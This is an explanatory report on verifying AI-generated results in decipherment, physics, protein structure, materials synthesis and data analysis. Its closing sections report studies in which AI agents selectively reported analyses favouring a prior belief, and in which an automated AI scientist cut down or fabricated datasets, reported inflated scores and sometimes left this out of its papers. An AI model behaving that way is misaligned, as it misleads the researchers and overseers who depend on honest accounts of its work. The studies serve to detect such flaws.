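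Heumann's team decided it needed an automatic pass-or-fail check that compared each rebuilt function with the original. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2, from 2009, and reports that 83% of the functions now match byte for byte. Readers still have to judge the rest in other ways.

AI has done so well at this work in large part because results can be compared automatically, although TechSpot points out that many recent successes built on years of volunteers' work. In October 2026 the hobbyist site decomp.dev announced that it was closing. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, quotes the site's administrator complaining that people race to release "half-baked, barely-functional" versions of games that others are still decompiling. Koebler also mentions AI-written clones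 of Adobe's and Microsoft's office and design software. If a clone's makers never try to match the original's bytes, checkers can only compare how the two programs behave, which brings back the problem of untested inputs.

### How much text a decipherment needs

When an old letter is in cipher, nobody has the original text to compare with a proposed solution. But if the message is long enough, a sensible reading is strong evidence that the solution is correct, and information theory gives an estimate of the length needed.

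In a simple substitution cipher, each letter of the alphabet always stands for another. The key is a rearrangement of the alphabet, so there are 26 × 25 × 24 × … × 1, or about 4 × 10²⁶, possible keys. Nearly all of them would turn the ciphertext into gibberish. The danger is that a wrong key might happen to give sensible English.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, calculated in the 1940s when this stops being likely. If all 26 letters were equally common and independent, each would carry log₂ 26, or about 4.7, bits of information. In real English, some letters are much more common than others and each helps predict the next, so a letter carries only about 1.5 bits. The difference of 3.2 bits, called the redundancy, means that each further letter eliminates about eight in nine of the remaining wrong keys.

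The uncertainty about the key, or its entropy, is log₂(26!), about 88.4 bits. After n letters, the expected number of wrong keys that still give sensible English is roughly 2 to the power 88.4 − 3.2n. At 20 letters that is about 22 million. At 40 letters it is about one in a trillion, so a wrong key would almost never work. The changeover comes where the exponent is zero:

unicity distance = key entropy ÷ redundancy per letter = 88.4 ÷ 3.2 ≈ 28 letters.

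Pommerening's *Theoretical Security* gets 27.6 from these figures, and the University of Miami's *Unicity Distance* gives 25. For short messages, the formula counts too many keys. York University's *Information Theory* (2005) notes that a 30-letter message contains only about 14 different letters, and keys that differ only in the other 12 give the same reading. With that correction and a redundancy of 2.7 bits, the estimate is 22. Shannon advised trusting a solution if the text is considerably longer than the unicity distance and being very suspicious of it if the text is about as long or shorter.

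The same calculation works for other ciphers if the key includes everything the solver was free to choose. In 1653 the Scottish writer Sir Thomas Urquhart published a book containing a puzzle of two lines of 32 numbers each. Jaff (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich*, reports that the model found a solution in 44 minutes. It uses 32 numbered petitions in the same book. The reader counts words into the first petition up to the first number in a line, takes the initial letter of that word, then does the same with the second number and the second petition, and so on. The first line reads "O God uphold King Charls the Second and", and the second line rhymes with it.

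Sixty-four letters of English contain about 205 bits of redundancy. Even if the model had tried a billion different rules, choosing among them would account for only about 30 bits, the redundancy in about ten letters. This comparison is rough because the first letters of words follow their own patterns, but the margin is very large. A reader doesn't need to know how many rules the model tried, and can redo the count by hand in an afternoon.

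Urquhart's longer cipher, from 1652, is less tidy. Its 285 numbers point to words on successive pages of another of his books. Jaff counts 275 of the positions as readable. Of these, 231 give the right letter exactly, and the other 44 are off by one to three words, for reasons such as hyphenation. If a solver could shift every position by up to three words either way, each would have seven options, or 2.8 bits per letter, which would cancel most of the redundancy. But this solution shifts only 44 positions. Choosing those positions and their shifts adds about 300 bits of freedom, against some 880 bits of redundancy, so the solution as a whole is still well supported.

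Nine letters in the fifth line remain unreadable. Someone who attributes this to misprints can propose almost any nine letters. At 1.5 bits per letter, about 12,000 of the possible fillings would pass as English before the rest of the sentence is taken into account. A long text can therefore have a well-supported solution even if some passages are guesses.

The best-known of the 2026 solutions is a French letter from 1809 to one of Napoleon's generals. According to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026), an AFP report, the engineer Carter Church solved it in six hours with GPT-6 Astra. Church went over the result for several evenings and then consulted Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers. The letter has about two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters, far more text than a simple substitution cipher needs for a unique solution. But ciphers of the period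 often used numbers for whole words or syllables, which makes the key much larger. If 500 numbers could each stand for any of 1,000 words or syllables, the key would hold about 5,000 bits, and a unique solution would require more than 1,500 letters of text. A number that occurs only once is particularly hard to confirm, because its meaning can't be checked against a second passage.

Church's model also had to transcribe the signs from one blurry scan of a reproduction printed in 1969, according to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026). Damage and poor copies raise the amount of text a solver needs. *Revisiting the Unicity Distance through a Channel Transmission Perspective* (2024) derives Shannon's formula by treating a cipher like a noisy telephone line, which suggests a way to account for bad handwriting. If every sign in a simple substitution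 could be either of two letters, each sign adds one bit of uncertainty. The useful redundancy falls from 3.2 bits per letter to 2.2, and the unicity distance rises from 28 letters to about 40. If every sign could be any of nine letters, the uncertainty cancels the redundancy and no amount of text is enough.

Tomokiyo told AFP that people had used AI to solve most of the ciphers on his list since mid-September, and that some of the rest might remain unsolved for years because there is less relevant data. If a message is too short for its key, readers can't distinguish even a correct solution from competing ones by reading it. Confirming it would require outside evidence, such as a surviving codebook or a copy of the letter in plain French. Similarly, the historian Breen (2026) argues in *AI labs need to start funding historical research* that the most important criterion for choosing historical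 problems for AI is whether someone can clearly prove or disprove a proposed solution. Jaff had told the model to avoid ciphers that could support many plausible answers.

### Physics answers without a reliable key

A number has no such redundancy, so a wrong one can look just like the right one. Graders usually compare the number with an answer key, which may also be wrong.

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists and gave them to AI agents. A formula can be written in many equivalent ways, so they fixed a value for each quantity and graded the resulting numbers. With web access, GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right. The graders had initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but after consulting the physicists they found subtle errors in the physicists' own solutions. The model's answers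 proved right once those errors were corrected. Two questions also left a convention open, so the final answer key allows for more than one choice.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) similarly reports that expert re-grading revealed broken evaluations in leading physics benchmarks. A disagreement between a model and the answer key is therefore a reason to check both. Errors they share can survive because people are less likely to recheck answers that match. Most agents in TheoPhysEval did about as well without web search, which Chandra and colleagues take as a sign that the models have memorised large parts of the literature. If so, two models may agree because they have memorised the same mistake.

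Physicists have other ways to test an answer. Suppose two weights hang from a string over a frictionless pulley, and a closed model gives the acceleration as g(m₁² − m₂²)/(m₁² + m₂²), where g is the acceleration of free fall. The units are right, since the units of mass cancel and leave those of acceleration. The limiting cases look right too. Equal weights don't accelerate, and if the second mass is zero, the first falls at g.

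The formula is still wrong, and recalculating the acceleration from energy conservation shows it. For masses of 2 kg and 1 kg, the formula gives 0.6g. When the heavier weight has dropped one metre and the lighter has risen one metre, gravity has released about 9.8 joules, but weights accelerating at 0.6g would have 17.6 joules of kinetic energy. The energy balances only if the acceleration is g/3, which agrees with the correct formula, g(m₁ − m₂)/(m₁ + m₂).

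Such checks can also settle part of a research problem. One TheoPhysEval question involves calculating the rate at which axions, hypothetical low-mass particles, turn into photons inside a material that can absorb energy only in lumps of 16.6 electronvolts (eV), for axions of 25 eV and of 15 eV. The lighter axion doesn't have enough energy to supply one lump, so its rate should be zero, and a checker can reject any other value without doing the full calculation. Checking units helps less here because the question sets the speed of light to 1, as physicists often do, so a missing factor of that speed doesn't change the units.

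A checker can also rerun a method on a case with a known answer. Two weaker agents tried to solve a four-dimensional black-hole problem with formulas from a paper on five dimensions. Reproducing the paper's own results would not have exposed the mismatch, because the formulas are correct in five dimensions. A checker would need a known result for a different number of dimensions, or a fresh derivation.

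*PHYRD* (2026), a collection of 106 theoretical physics problems, warns that numerical agreement alone does not show that an analytical argument is valid. The wrong pulley formula agrees with the right one whenever the masses are equal or one of them is zero. An independent calculation that confirms the published number is enough for someone who needs only that number, but anyone who wants to use the formula elsewhere should also try it at values the developer didn't choose.

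## Structures, materials and syntheses tested in the laboratory

No calculation can show for certain that a predicted crystal will form in a furnace, so someone has to make the material and measure it. Because laboratory work is slow, checkers usually screen out physically impossible candidates on a computer first, then make or obtain the rest and measure them.

### Screening for impossible shapes

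A predicted protein or drug molecule is a list of atoms with three coordinates each, and chemists know from a century of measurements how far apart atoms sit. A single bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.54 ångströms long (1 Å is a ten-billionth of a metre), so a predicted length of 1.9 Å is almost certainly wrong. Carbon atoms in separate molecules rarely come closer than about 3.2 Å, and a structure that places them 2 Å apart contains a clash. A program can test every bond and every close pair of atoms in a protein within seconds.

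These tests are especially useful in docking, which means predicting how a small molecule sits in a protein's pocket. Researchers often count a prediction as correct if its atoms lie within about 2 Å of their measured positions on average. A prediction can meet that standard even if the molecule's rings are bent or some of its atoms overlap with the protein. The free program PoseBusters looks for such faults by testing bond lengths and angles, the flatness of rings, and overlaps within the molecule and with the protein. *PoseBusters* (2023), the paper that introduced it, found that the AI docking methods of the time failed to produce physically valid poses or to generalise to new protein sequences. The program needs only coordinates, so it works equally well on a closed model's output.

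Passing the program's checks is weak evidence that a structure is correct, though. A perfectly shaped molecule placed in the wrong pocket can pass, and a developer can run the program first and publish only the structures that pass.

### The model's own confidence score

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, gives each amino acid in a protein a score from 0 to 100 called pLDDT. The score estimates how well the predicted distances between that amino acid and its neighbours will match a measured structure. AlphaFold computes the score and the coordinates from the same input with the same network, so whatever causes a wrong shape may also cause a high score. A high pLDDT is therefore not an independent check, and it is informative only because outsiders have compared many such scores with measurements.

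Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) made one of these comparisons using X-ray crystallography in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*. Crystallographers compute a map of where a crystal's electrons are from the pattern of X-rays it scatters. The pattern shows how strong each scattered wave is but not how the waves line up, so crystallographers often fill in the missing information from an approximate model. According to *AlphaFold two years on*, AlphaFold's predictions now often serve as that model, even for a protein designed from scratch. Checking a prediction against a map can then be circular, because a map computed with help from the prediction may end up looking like it.

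Terwilliger and colleagues built 102 maps with help from AlphaFold and without the structures that crystallographers had already published, so any bias in the maps should have favoured AlphaFold. Even so, its predictions had an average correlation of only 0.56 with the maps, compared with 0.86 for the published structures. Some predictions were right in each part but bent overall, and correcting for this raised the average to 0.67.

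Proteins flex, so two good experiments on the same protein also disagree somewhat. When the same protein had crystallised in two different arrangements, the two measured structures typically differed by 0.6 Å, while AlphaFold's predictions typically differed from measurement by 1.0 Å. About 7% of the predicted side chains (the parts of each residue that stick out from the chain) were clearly incompatible with the maps, compared with 2% for the pairs of experiments. The share was also 7% among 733 residues that researchers had singled out in their papers, so these errors were as common in the parts of a protein that biologists care about as in the rest.

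The pLDDT scores did separate better regions from worse ones:

| pLDDT | Median error | Share of residues off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |

An error of 1 Å is acceptable when comparing the overall shapes of distantly related proteins, but may be too large when designing a drug to fit a pocket. One in ten of the highest-scoring residues was off by more than 2 Å.

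These figures are for AlphaFold 2, and the scores have since improved. CASP is a regular contest in which entrants predict protein structures that are not yet public. *Model Quality Assessment for CASP16* evaluates confidence scores on 93 protein domains and finds that the most accurate scores came from entrants who had used AlphaFold 3, a newer system that Google DeepMind released with restrictions. Low scores can also be misleading. *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures* identifies 551 predictions with a long low-scoring stretch that still looks like real protein. Some of these stretches match measured structures, but only 35 of the predictions had a measured structure that covered enough of the stretch to compare.

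Evidence that a confidence score is accurate applies only to the model and the kinds of protein tested. If a new closed model gives a residue a score of 95, readers have no comparable evidence for that score. Choosing designs by their scores also makes the scores weaker evidence, because it favours designs whose scores are too high.

A checker who compares a prediction with a public database should also make sure that the entry comes from an experiment. *Duplicate entries in the Protein Data Bank* reports that some entries in the main archive of protein structures present computer models of how a small molecule binds as measurements.

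### Designed proteins and hit rates

Designers also use AI to propose binders, which are proteins meant to attach to a chosen target, such as a protein on the surface of a virus. A laboratory can test a binder using little more than its published amino acid sequence. The laboratory orders DNA that encodes the sequence, puts it into bacteria or other cells, purifies the protein they make, and measures whether it sticks to the target. In a common set-up, the binder flows past a target fixed to a sensor, and the sensor's signal rises as molecules attach and falls as they detach. The laboratory should also test the binder against an unrelated target, because some proteins stick to almost anything.

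A design that binds is a hit, but what counts as binding depends on the concentration. If the binder is present at concentration c, the share of target molecules it occupies is

c ÷ (c + K),

where K is the dissociation constant, which is smaller for tighter binders. With K at 1,000 nanomolar, a binder at 10,000 nanomolar occupies 91% of the targets, which looks like a clear hit. At 10 nanomolar it occupies 1% and may be invisible. Two laboratories could test the same designs and report very different hit rates.

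Selective reporting can inflate the hit rates that developers like to quote. Suppose 5% of a model's designs bind, and a company tests 20 designs against each of ten targets. It gets one hit per target on average, but there is a 54% chance that at least one target yields three or more. If the company reported only that target, it could truthfully announce a hit rate of 15% or higher. By contrast, choosing the most promising designs by computer before any test is a legitimate part of the method, although the hit rate then describes the model together with its filter.

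As with published theorems, outsiders can confirm each binder but can't infer the number of failures. To test the hit rate itself, they could choose the targets, have the developer submit a fixed list of designs, and send every one of them to an independent laboratory. The developer would have to run the model on request but wouldn't have to give anyone else access to it. (Whether a binder would help patients is a separate and much harder question.)

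### When a synthesis fails

A model may also propose a synthesis, a recipe for making a substance. One successful run confirms that the recipe works, provided the chemist has identified the product correctly. A failed run is weaker evidence against the recipe, because damp powder or a furnace that ran too cool could also have caused the failure.

Suppose a reader thinks a recipe is as likely to be right as wrong, and that a right recipe works half the time for someone who hasn't used it before. After one failure, the chance that the recipe is right drops from 1/2 to 1/3. After three failures it is 1/9 if the failures are independent, but three attempts in the same faulty furnace provide little more evidence than one.

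The A-Lab is a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Its robots mix powders, heat them and record an X-ray pattern of the product. Software then analyzes the pattern to identify the product and picks the next recipe. The corrected version of a disputed paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), reports that the A-Lab tried 353 recipes for 57 compounds in 17 days. It made 36 of the compounds, four more were doubtful, and 17 did not form.

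Most of those 17 failures are weak evidence against the predictions. In 11 cases the reactions were too slow for the A-Lab's standard four hours at full heat. Two more of the compounds formed when people reground some of the failed samples by hand and heated them further. For another of the 17, an ingredient evaporated before it could react. The researchers blame the original calculations for only three.

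The success rate also depends heavily on what people count. The A-Lab succeeded with 63% of its compounds but only 30% of its recipes. Including the regrinding raises the first figure to 67%, and leaving out the three compounds with faulty calculations as well would bring it to 70%.

### Identifying the product

All of these success rates assume that the chemists correctly identified what they made. For molecules, they mostly use mass spectrometry and nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR). A mass spectrometer weighs molecules precisely, but ethanol and dimethyl ether weigh the same because they contain the same atoms. NMR can distinguish them because it detects the surroundings of each hydrogen atom, which are of three kinds in ethanol and one in dimethyl ether. Ordinary NMR can't tell a molecule apart from its mirror image, so chemists often need several methods.

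Mistakes happen even in prominent work. In *Author Correction*, Granda, Donina and colleagues (2019) revised their *Nature* paper about a synthesis robot guided by machine learning because they had misidentified one of its compounds.

X-ray diffraction is the usual method for crystalline powders. Layers of atoms reflect X-rays strongly only at certain angles, which depend on the distance between the layers, so each crystal gives a series of peaks. In Rietveld refinement, researchers guess a structure, calculate the pattern it would give, and adjust the guess until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. Different structures can give nearly the same pattern, so a good fit doesn't prove that the structure is right. A mixture of known substances may also explain the peaks as well as a single new substance would.

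### The A-Lab dispute

In November 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues announced in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that the A-Lab had made 41 novel compounds out of 58 attempted. Chemistry World (2024) reports that Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon raised "very serious problems" with the paper on social media. Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then offered to work with him on a full analysis.

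Leeman, Liu and colleagues, including Palgrave and Schoop, had the measurements only as plots in the A-Lab paper's supplement, not as numbers. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) describes how they recovered the data. Their software had trouble picking out the green dots that marked the observed data, so they traced two other curves in each plot, the calculated pattern and the difference between observed and calculated, and added them together. They then refined the recovered data with the same program that the A-Lab had used. They warned that the recovered data were of lower quality than the original and that their own fits were not definitive.

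Of the 43 products they examined, the A-Lab's team had classed 36 as full successes. Leeman and colleagues found at least one fault in 35 of these:

| Fault | Cases out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the data very poorly | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the metal atoms are ordered as predicted, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
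| The compound is right but already reported | 3 |

The most common fault involves disorder. In many crystals, two metals share the same set of positions at random. Standard calculations can't easily represent this mixing, so they assign each metal its own positions. A database of such calculations may then list an ordered compound as new even though chemists have known the disordered one for decades.

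One of the predicted compounds was Mg₃NiO₄, in which magnesium and nickel atoms would occupy separate positions. This ordering makes alternate layers of atoms slightly different, and the pattern repeats every 4.2 Å. By Bragg's law, with the usual X-ray wavelength of 1.54 Å,

sin θ = 1.54 ÷ (2 × 4.2) ≈ 0.183,

so θ is about 10.6° and a peak should appear at twice that angle, near 21.1°. If the metals are mixed at random, all the layers are alike on average, the reflections from neighbouring layers cancel and the peak disappears. The A-Lab's pattern had no such peak.

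The spacing suggested that the sample was instead a random mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide. The repeating unit is 4.214 Å wide in magnesium oxide and 4.172 Å wide in nickel oxide, and mixtures fall in between in proportion to their content. The A-Lab's sample measured 4.203 Å, about a quarter of the way from magnesium oxide to nickel oxide, as a random mixture of three parts magnesium to one part nickel should. Chemists have studied such mixtures for many years. Mg₃NiO₄ is also one of the two compounds that formed only after people reground the samples, so whether that later attempt succeeded depends on whether a random mixture counts as the compound.

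In other cases the measurements couldn't settle the question. The peak that would confirm one ordered compound of magnesium, copper and vanadium lies at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's scans began at 10°. Some other compounds contained metals with nearly the same number of electrons, such as tin and antimony, which are very hard to distinguish with X-rays. Leeman and colleagues noted that the lead–antimony compounds on the list are related to Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used.

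They concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Three of the predicted compounds had probably formed, which would be a success rate of 5%, but other researchers had already reported all three.

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, had replied to Palgrave's first criticisms in December 2023. According to Chemistry World, he posted more data, which he argued confirmed the syntheses. He conceded that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. This is a reasonable defence of the automation, but it does not answer the criticism, because readers of a paper about novel materials want to know whether the materials are novel.

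The formal correction came in January 2026, more than two years after the paper. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, in *Author Correction*, write that "novel" meant new to the prediction platform and not necessarily new to science. They changed the title, dropped one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, and refitted the patterns by hand. Reviewers assessed the new analysis. It upheld 36 of the remaining 40 successes and found four inconclusive. (These 36 are not the same set as the 36 that Leeman and colleagues examined.)

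The corrected paper counts a compound as made if it formed in either an ordered or a partly disordered version, and it acknowledges earlier reports of the same or similar compositions for many of the targets. Both sides can therefore be right about much of the list, because the A-Lab may well have made something with the intended composition and basic structure while the ordered compound in the database never formed. Leeman and colleagues object that order changes a material's magnetic and electrical properties, so the two versions shouldn't count as one. Their argument is stronger when the claim is a discovery, but the broader definition is fair if the question is only whether a robot can make a powder with a given composition.

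Settling these questions required the A-Lab's diffraction data but not its models. The critics had to reconstruct the data from pictures because the paper did not supply them in a usable form. Publishing each pattern as a file of numbers, with the instrument settings, would have saved them that work and given them better data.

### A second case, with better data

In 2025, Microsoft researchers reported making a disordered version of TaCr₂O₆, a compound they had proposed using MatterGen, a model that generates crystal structures. Outsiders could access their diffraction data and refinement settings.

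Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, found that the settings of the published crystal model kept the atoms perfectly still, which is impossible because atoms in a crystal always vibrate a little. That error distorts the estimated proportions of the metals. When Juelsholt restored the vibration and started from TaCrO₄, a compound first reported in 1971, the fit improved and the proportions moved close to those of that compound. MatterGen's reference data included TaCrO₄, but its novelty check had missed the match.

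Juelsholt calls the two compounds identical, which is slightly too strong. The exact proportions that MatterGen proposed had never appeared in the literature, but they belong to a well-studied series of mixtures whose proportions chemists can vary continuously. Juelsholt also warns that the new proportions may be inaccurate, because the Microsoft team had not described its instrument. The check used the measurements and a list of the reference data, and did not involve running MatterGen.

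### The GNoME database

On the same day as the A-Lab paper, Google DeepMind published *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, which introduced the GNoME system. The company announced 2.2 million new crystal structures, listed nearly 400,000 of them as stable, and called this an order-of-magnitude expansion in known stable materials.

Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, examined the list without synthesizing any of the compounds. They found "scant evidence for compounds that fulfill the trifecta of novelty, credibility, and utility". About 11% of the stable entries contain radioactive elements such as actinium, which are too scarce or too dangerous for most uses. Other entries assign separate positions to metals so similar that they would almost certainly mix, a problem also found in the A-Lab's targets.

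The whole list shows signs of this problem. Separating similar atoms lowers a crystal's symmetry, and the four most common symmetry types on GNoME's list, which make up about a third of its entries, all lack a centre of symmetry. Among measured crystals, only one of the 24 most common types lacks such a centre, and it accounts for about 1% of them. Anyone with the list can count its symmetry types.

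Cheetham and Seshadri also picked ten entries at random and found that each had a known structure type. The compounds themselves could still be new, since a new combination of elements can adopt a known structure, and they call one of the ten impressive for that reason. The sample is also small. If a quarter of the list, nearly 100,000 compounds, had structures with no known counterpart, a random sample of ten would still include none of them about 6% of the time.

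Google DeepMind said that it stood by "all claims" in its paper, according to Silicon Republic. The disagreement is partly about wording. GNoME's calculations are evidence that a structure is stable at absolute zero, and the critics have not shown that they are generally wrong. But "materials known to humanity" suggests substances that someone could make and use, and nobody has measurements for most of the structures on the list.

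### What each check costs

Checking whether a crystal is new now takes very little computing. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* (Widdowson and Kurlin, 2025) compares crystals by listing the distances from each atom to its 100 nearest neighbours. These lists stay the same however someone describes the crystal, and change only slightly if the atoms move slightly. The method found near-duplicates of all 43 A-Lab products in two large databases within seconds on an ordinary desktop computer. It ignores which elements the atoms are, so a chemist still has to judge whether a match is the same compound. A match may also be a deliberate repeat. *Duplicate dilemma* (Johnson, Bruno and colleagues) mentions a molecule nicknamed ROY, famous for its many crystal forms, that has more than 90 entries in one database.

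Making a material takes much longer than scanning it with X-rays. The A-Lab warmed its samples to 300 °C at two degrees a minute, which takes over two hours, then heated them faster to the final temperature and held them there for four hours. The X-ray scan took only eight minutes. With four furnaces that hold eight samples each, the laboratory tested an average of about 21 recipes a day. Errors in interpreting the X-ray patterns went uncorrected for two years.

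A designed protein takes minutes of computing to generate and typically a few weeks to make and test. If it binds, determining its structure can take months more. AlphaFold's developers have released predicted structures for 200 million proteins. Even if laboratories could measure 1,000 of those structures a day, they would need almost 550 years to measure them all. At its 2023 pace of 57 attempted compounds in 17 days, the A-Lab would need more than 300 years to attempt all the materials GNoME lists as stable.

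Laboratories can't test every proposed compound, but they can test a random sample. Attempting a hundred compounds drawn at random would estimate the share that a laboratory can make to within about ten percentage points, and the A-Lab could attempt that many in a month. Its 57 targets were not a random sample, because the researchers excluded rare, toxic and air-sensitive materials and chose compounds with easily obtained ingredients. A random sample would include many compounds that are harder to make. Because a failed synthesis doesn't prove that a compound can't be made, the result would be a minimum for the share that someone could make.

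## Findings drawn from data

A laboratory that attempts a random sample of compounds can report how many it tried, but readers of a finished data analysis usually don't see how many other analyses the model ran first. A result that looks striking on its own may be worthless if the model ran many analyses before finding it.

### One finding from a hundred attempts

Suppose a closed model receives survey data on headaches and 100 foods, none of which affects headaches. The model tests each food at the usual 5% threshold, counting a link as a finding if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. Each test therefore has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 100 find nothing is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The model then has about a 99.4% chance of at least one false finding, and on average it will have five.

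Suppose an AI system tests 100 possible links between foods and health, none of them real, and counts any p-value below 0.05 as a finding. (The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a link at least as strong as the one observed.) If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is 99.4%. The system then publishes one, that people who eat pears have fewer headaches, with a p-value of 0.03. A researcher who had suspected pears from the start and tested nothing else could have published the same data, code and conclusion. Rerunning the pear analysis gives 0.03 again because the arithmetic is correct. Real analyses of one dataset overlap, which lowers the 99.4%, but the chance of a false finding usually stays well above 5%.

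A reader who knew about all 100 tests could correct for them by dividing the threshold by 100. The pear result would then need a p-value below 0.0005, and it would fail.

### What a fresh sample repairs

Someone who checks a finding on a fresh sample doesn't need to know how many foods the model tried before. If they survey new people and test only pears, a false link has a 5% chance of passing. That figure holds only for a single test. If the model tests all five of its false findings on the new sample, the chance that at least one passes is 23%.

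Guarding against chance findings takes more data. A developer can avoid a second survey by setting aside half of the first one, but smaller samples miss more real effects. A study with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect has only a 51% chance with half the participants. Keeping the 80% chance after correcting the significance threshold for 100 tests takes about 2.4 times as many participants.

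New data can't correct an error that affects both samples. If the survey question was misleading, or if people who eat pears also sleep better, a second survey will have the same error.

Researchers often guard against hidden attempts by preregistering, which means publishing the analysis plan before collecting the data. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that this fails when the research instrument is a language model, because a researcher can run a released model at any time, try many analyses, and then register the one that worked. The paper proposes registering a plan for a model that doesn't exist yet. An old public dataset has the same weakness, because a plan registered today may reflect results its author has already seen.

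### Opposite answers from the same data

AI has made it very cheap to analyze data in a hundred different ways. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had each AI agent fit 100 statistical models, ten at a time, and then choose one to report. A run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. The agents worked on four disputed questions, including whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. Every agent had instructions to be rigorous but also started with a short statement of belief on one side of the debate.

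The two sides' results barely differed in the first round. The gap grew as the agents saw their results and decided what to try next, and the final choice of what to report widened it further. On immigration, it reached 72% of the gap between human researchers with opposing views who had analysed the same survey. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures so that they had no real connection with people's attitudes, the two sides still reported different effects.

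An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 reports. Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field read 40 of the reports, three people to each, and in 31 cases at least two of the three found no major error. They worked from summaries that were about as detailed as a typical publication and left out the 99 analyses the agent had set aside.

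Miao and colleagues propose a check that works without knowing how many attempts were originally made. AI agents with different starting beliefs produce many analyses of the same data. The checker discards those that fail review and compares the published result with the rest. The resulting "m-value" is twice the share of analyses that are at least as extreme as the published result in the same direction. If 30 of 2,000 analyses give an estimate at or below the published one, m is 2 × 0.015 = 0.03. For the immigration question, the agents produced 4,392 acceptable analyses for about $100, and 71% of them gave a negative effect.

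If the human researchers had picked at random from such a set, 5% of their results would have had an m-value below 0.05. The actual share was 13.5%, which Miao and colleagues read as a sign of selective reporting. But about a fifth of the human analyses used methods that the agents never tried, and an unusual method is sometimes the best one. A low m-value is therefore a reason to ask how the analysts got their result, not proof that it is wrong. Outsiders who have the data can use any capable AI to compute the m-value of a closed model's finding. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt the set with another company's model, 93% of the results stayed on the same side of 0.05.

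Agents vary in how strongly they favour a preferred answer. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), telling agents to pick, from defensible approaches, the result closest to the hypothesis barely moved their estimates. The share of estimates that were significantly negative rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for another, differences small enough to be due to chance. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) reports more selection. When coding agents repeatedly reanalysed data from Card and Krueger's minimum wage study, their p-values bunched just below 0.05, mostly because the agents had searched through ways to set up the analysis, including how to measure employment.

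### What the paper leaves out

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested directly how much a reader misses without the process record. They looked for four flaws in the work of two open-source AI scientists, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2:

- choosing easy benchmarks, the standard datasets on which researchers compare methods;
- data leakage, where information from the test data reaches the model during training;
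- metric misuse, where a system reports whichever measure of success looks best;
- post-hoc selection, where a system tries many versions on the test data and reports the winner.

Luo and colleagues invented a task so that it could not have been in any model's training data. The systems had to develop a program that checks whether a string of coloured shapes follows a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth shape is red".

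To test for the first flaw, each system was asked to choose four of 20 datasets that differed in difficulty and had meaningless names. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs where it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 picked from the easiest of five groups 47% of the time when it could see the best existing scores, and 18% when it couldn't.

Luo and colleagues tested for leakage by secretly reversing 20% or 30% of the test answers, so even a perfect rule would score only about 80% or 70%. Neither system looked at the answers, but The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100% in four of its 20 runs. It had cut down the dataset or made up a new one, and it sometimes left this out of its papers.

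The test for metric misuse gave each system two equally good measures, one of which was set up to make results look worse. Neither system consistently picked the one that made results look better. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure its instructions listed first, and The AI Scientist v2 sometimes substituted its own measures.

Post-hoc selection was the clearest failure. Each system chose the best of five versions of a project, first with the real test scores and then with scores swapped so that the version with the worst training results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that version before the swap, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the figure rose from 1% to 10%.

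Luo and colleagues then tested whether an auditor could spot the flaws. For each flaw, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it, and planted the flaw by hand where it was rare. A Gemini model judged each project twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Flaw | Correct verdicts, paper alone | Correct verdicts, with logs and code | Flawed projects caught, paper alone | Flawed projects caught, with logs and code |
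|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 67% | 87% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 47% | 83% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 42% | 76% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% | 32% | 67% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 47% | 78% |

The auditor did no better than chance when it had only the paper. Access to the record made the audit useful but not reliable, because the auditor still flagged 30% of the sound projects. If one project in ten were flawed, fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be right. A newer model might do better with the logs, but it could hardly do much better at detecting post-hoc selection from the paper alone, because the paper doesn't include the discarded versions.

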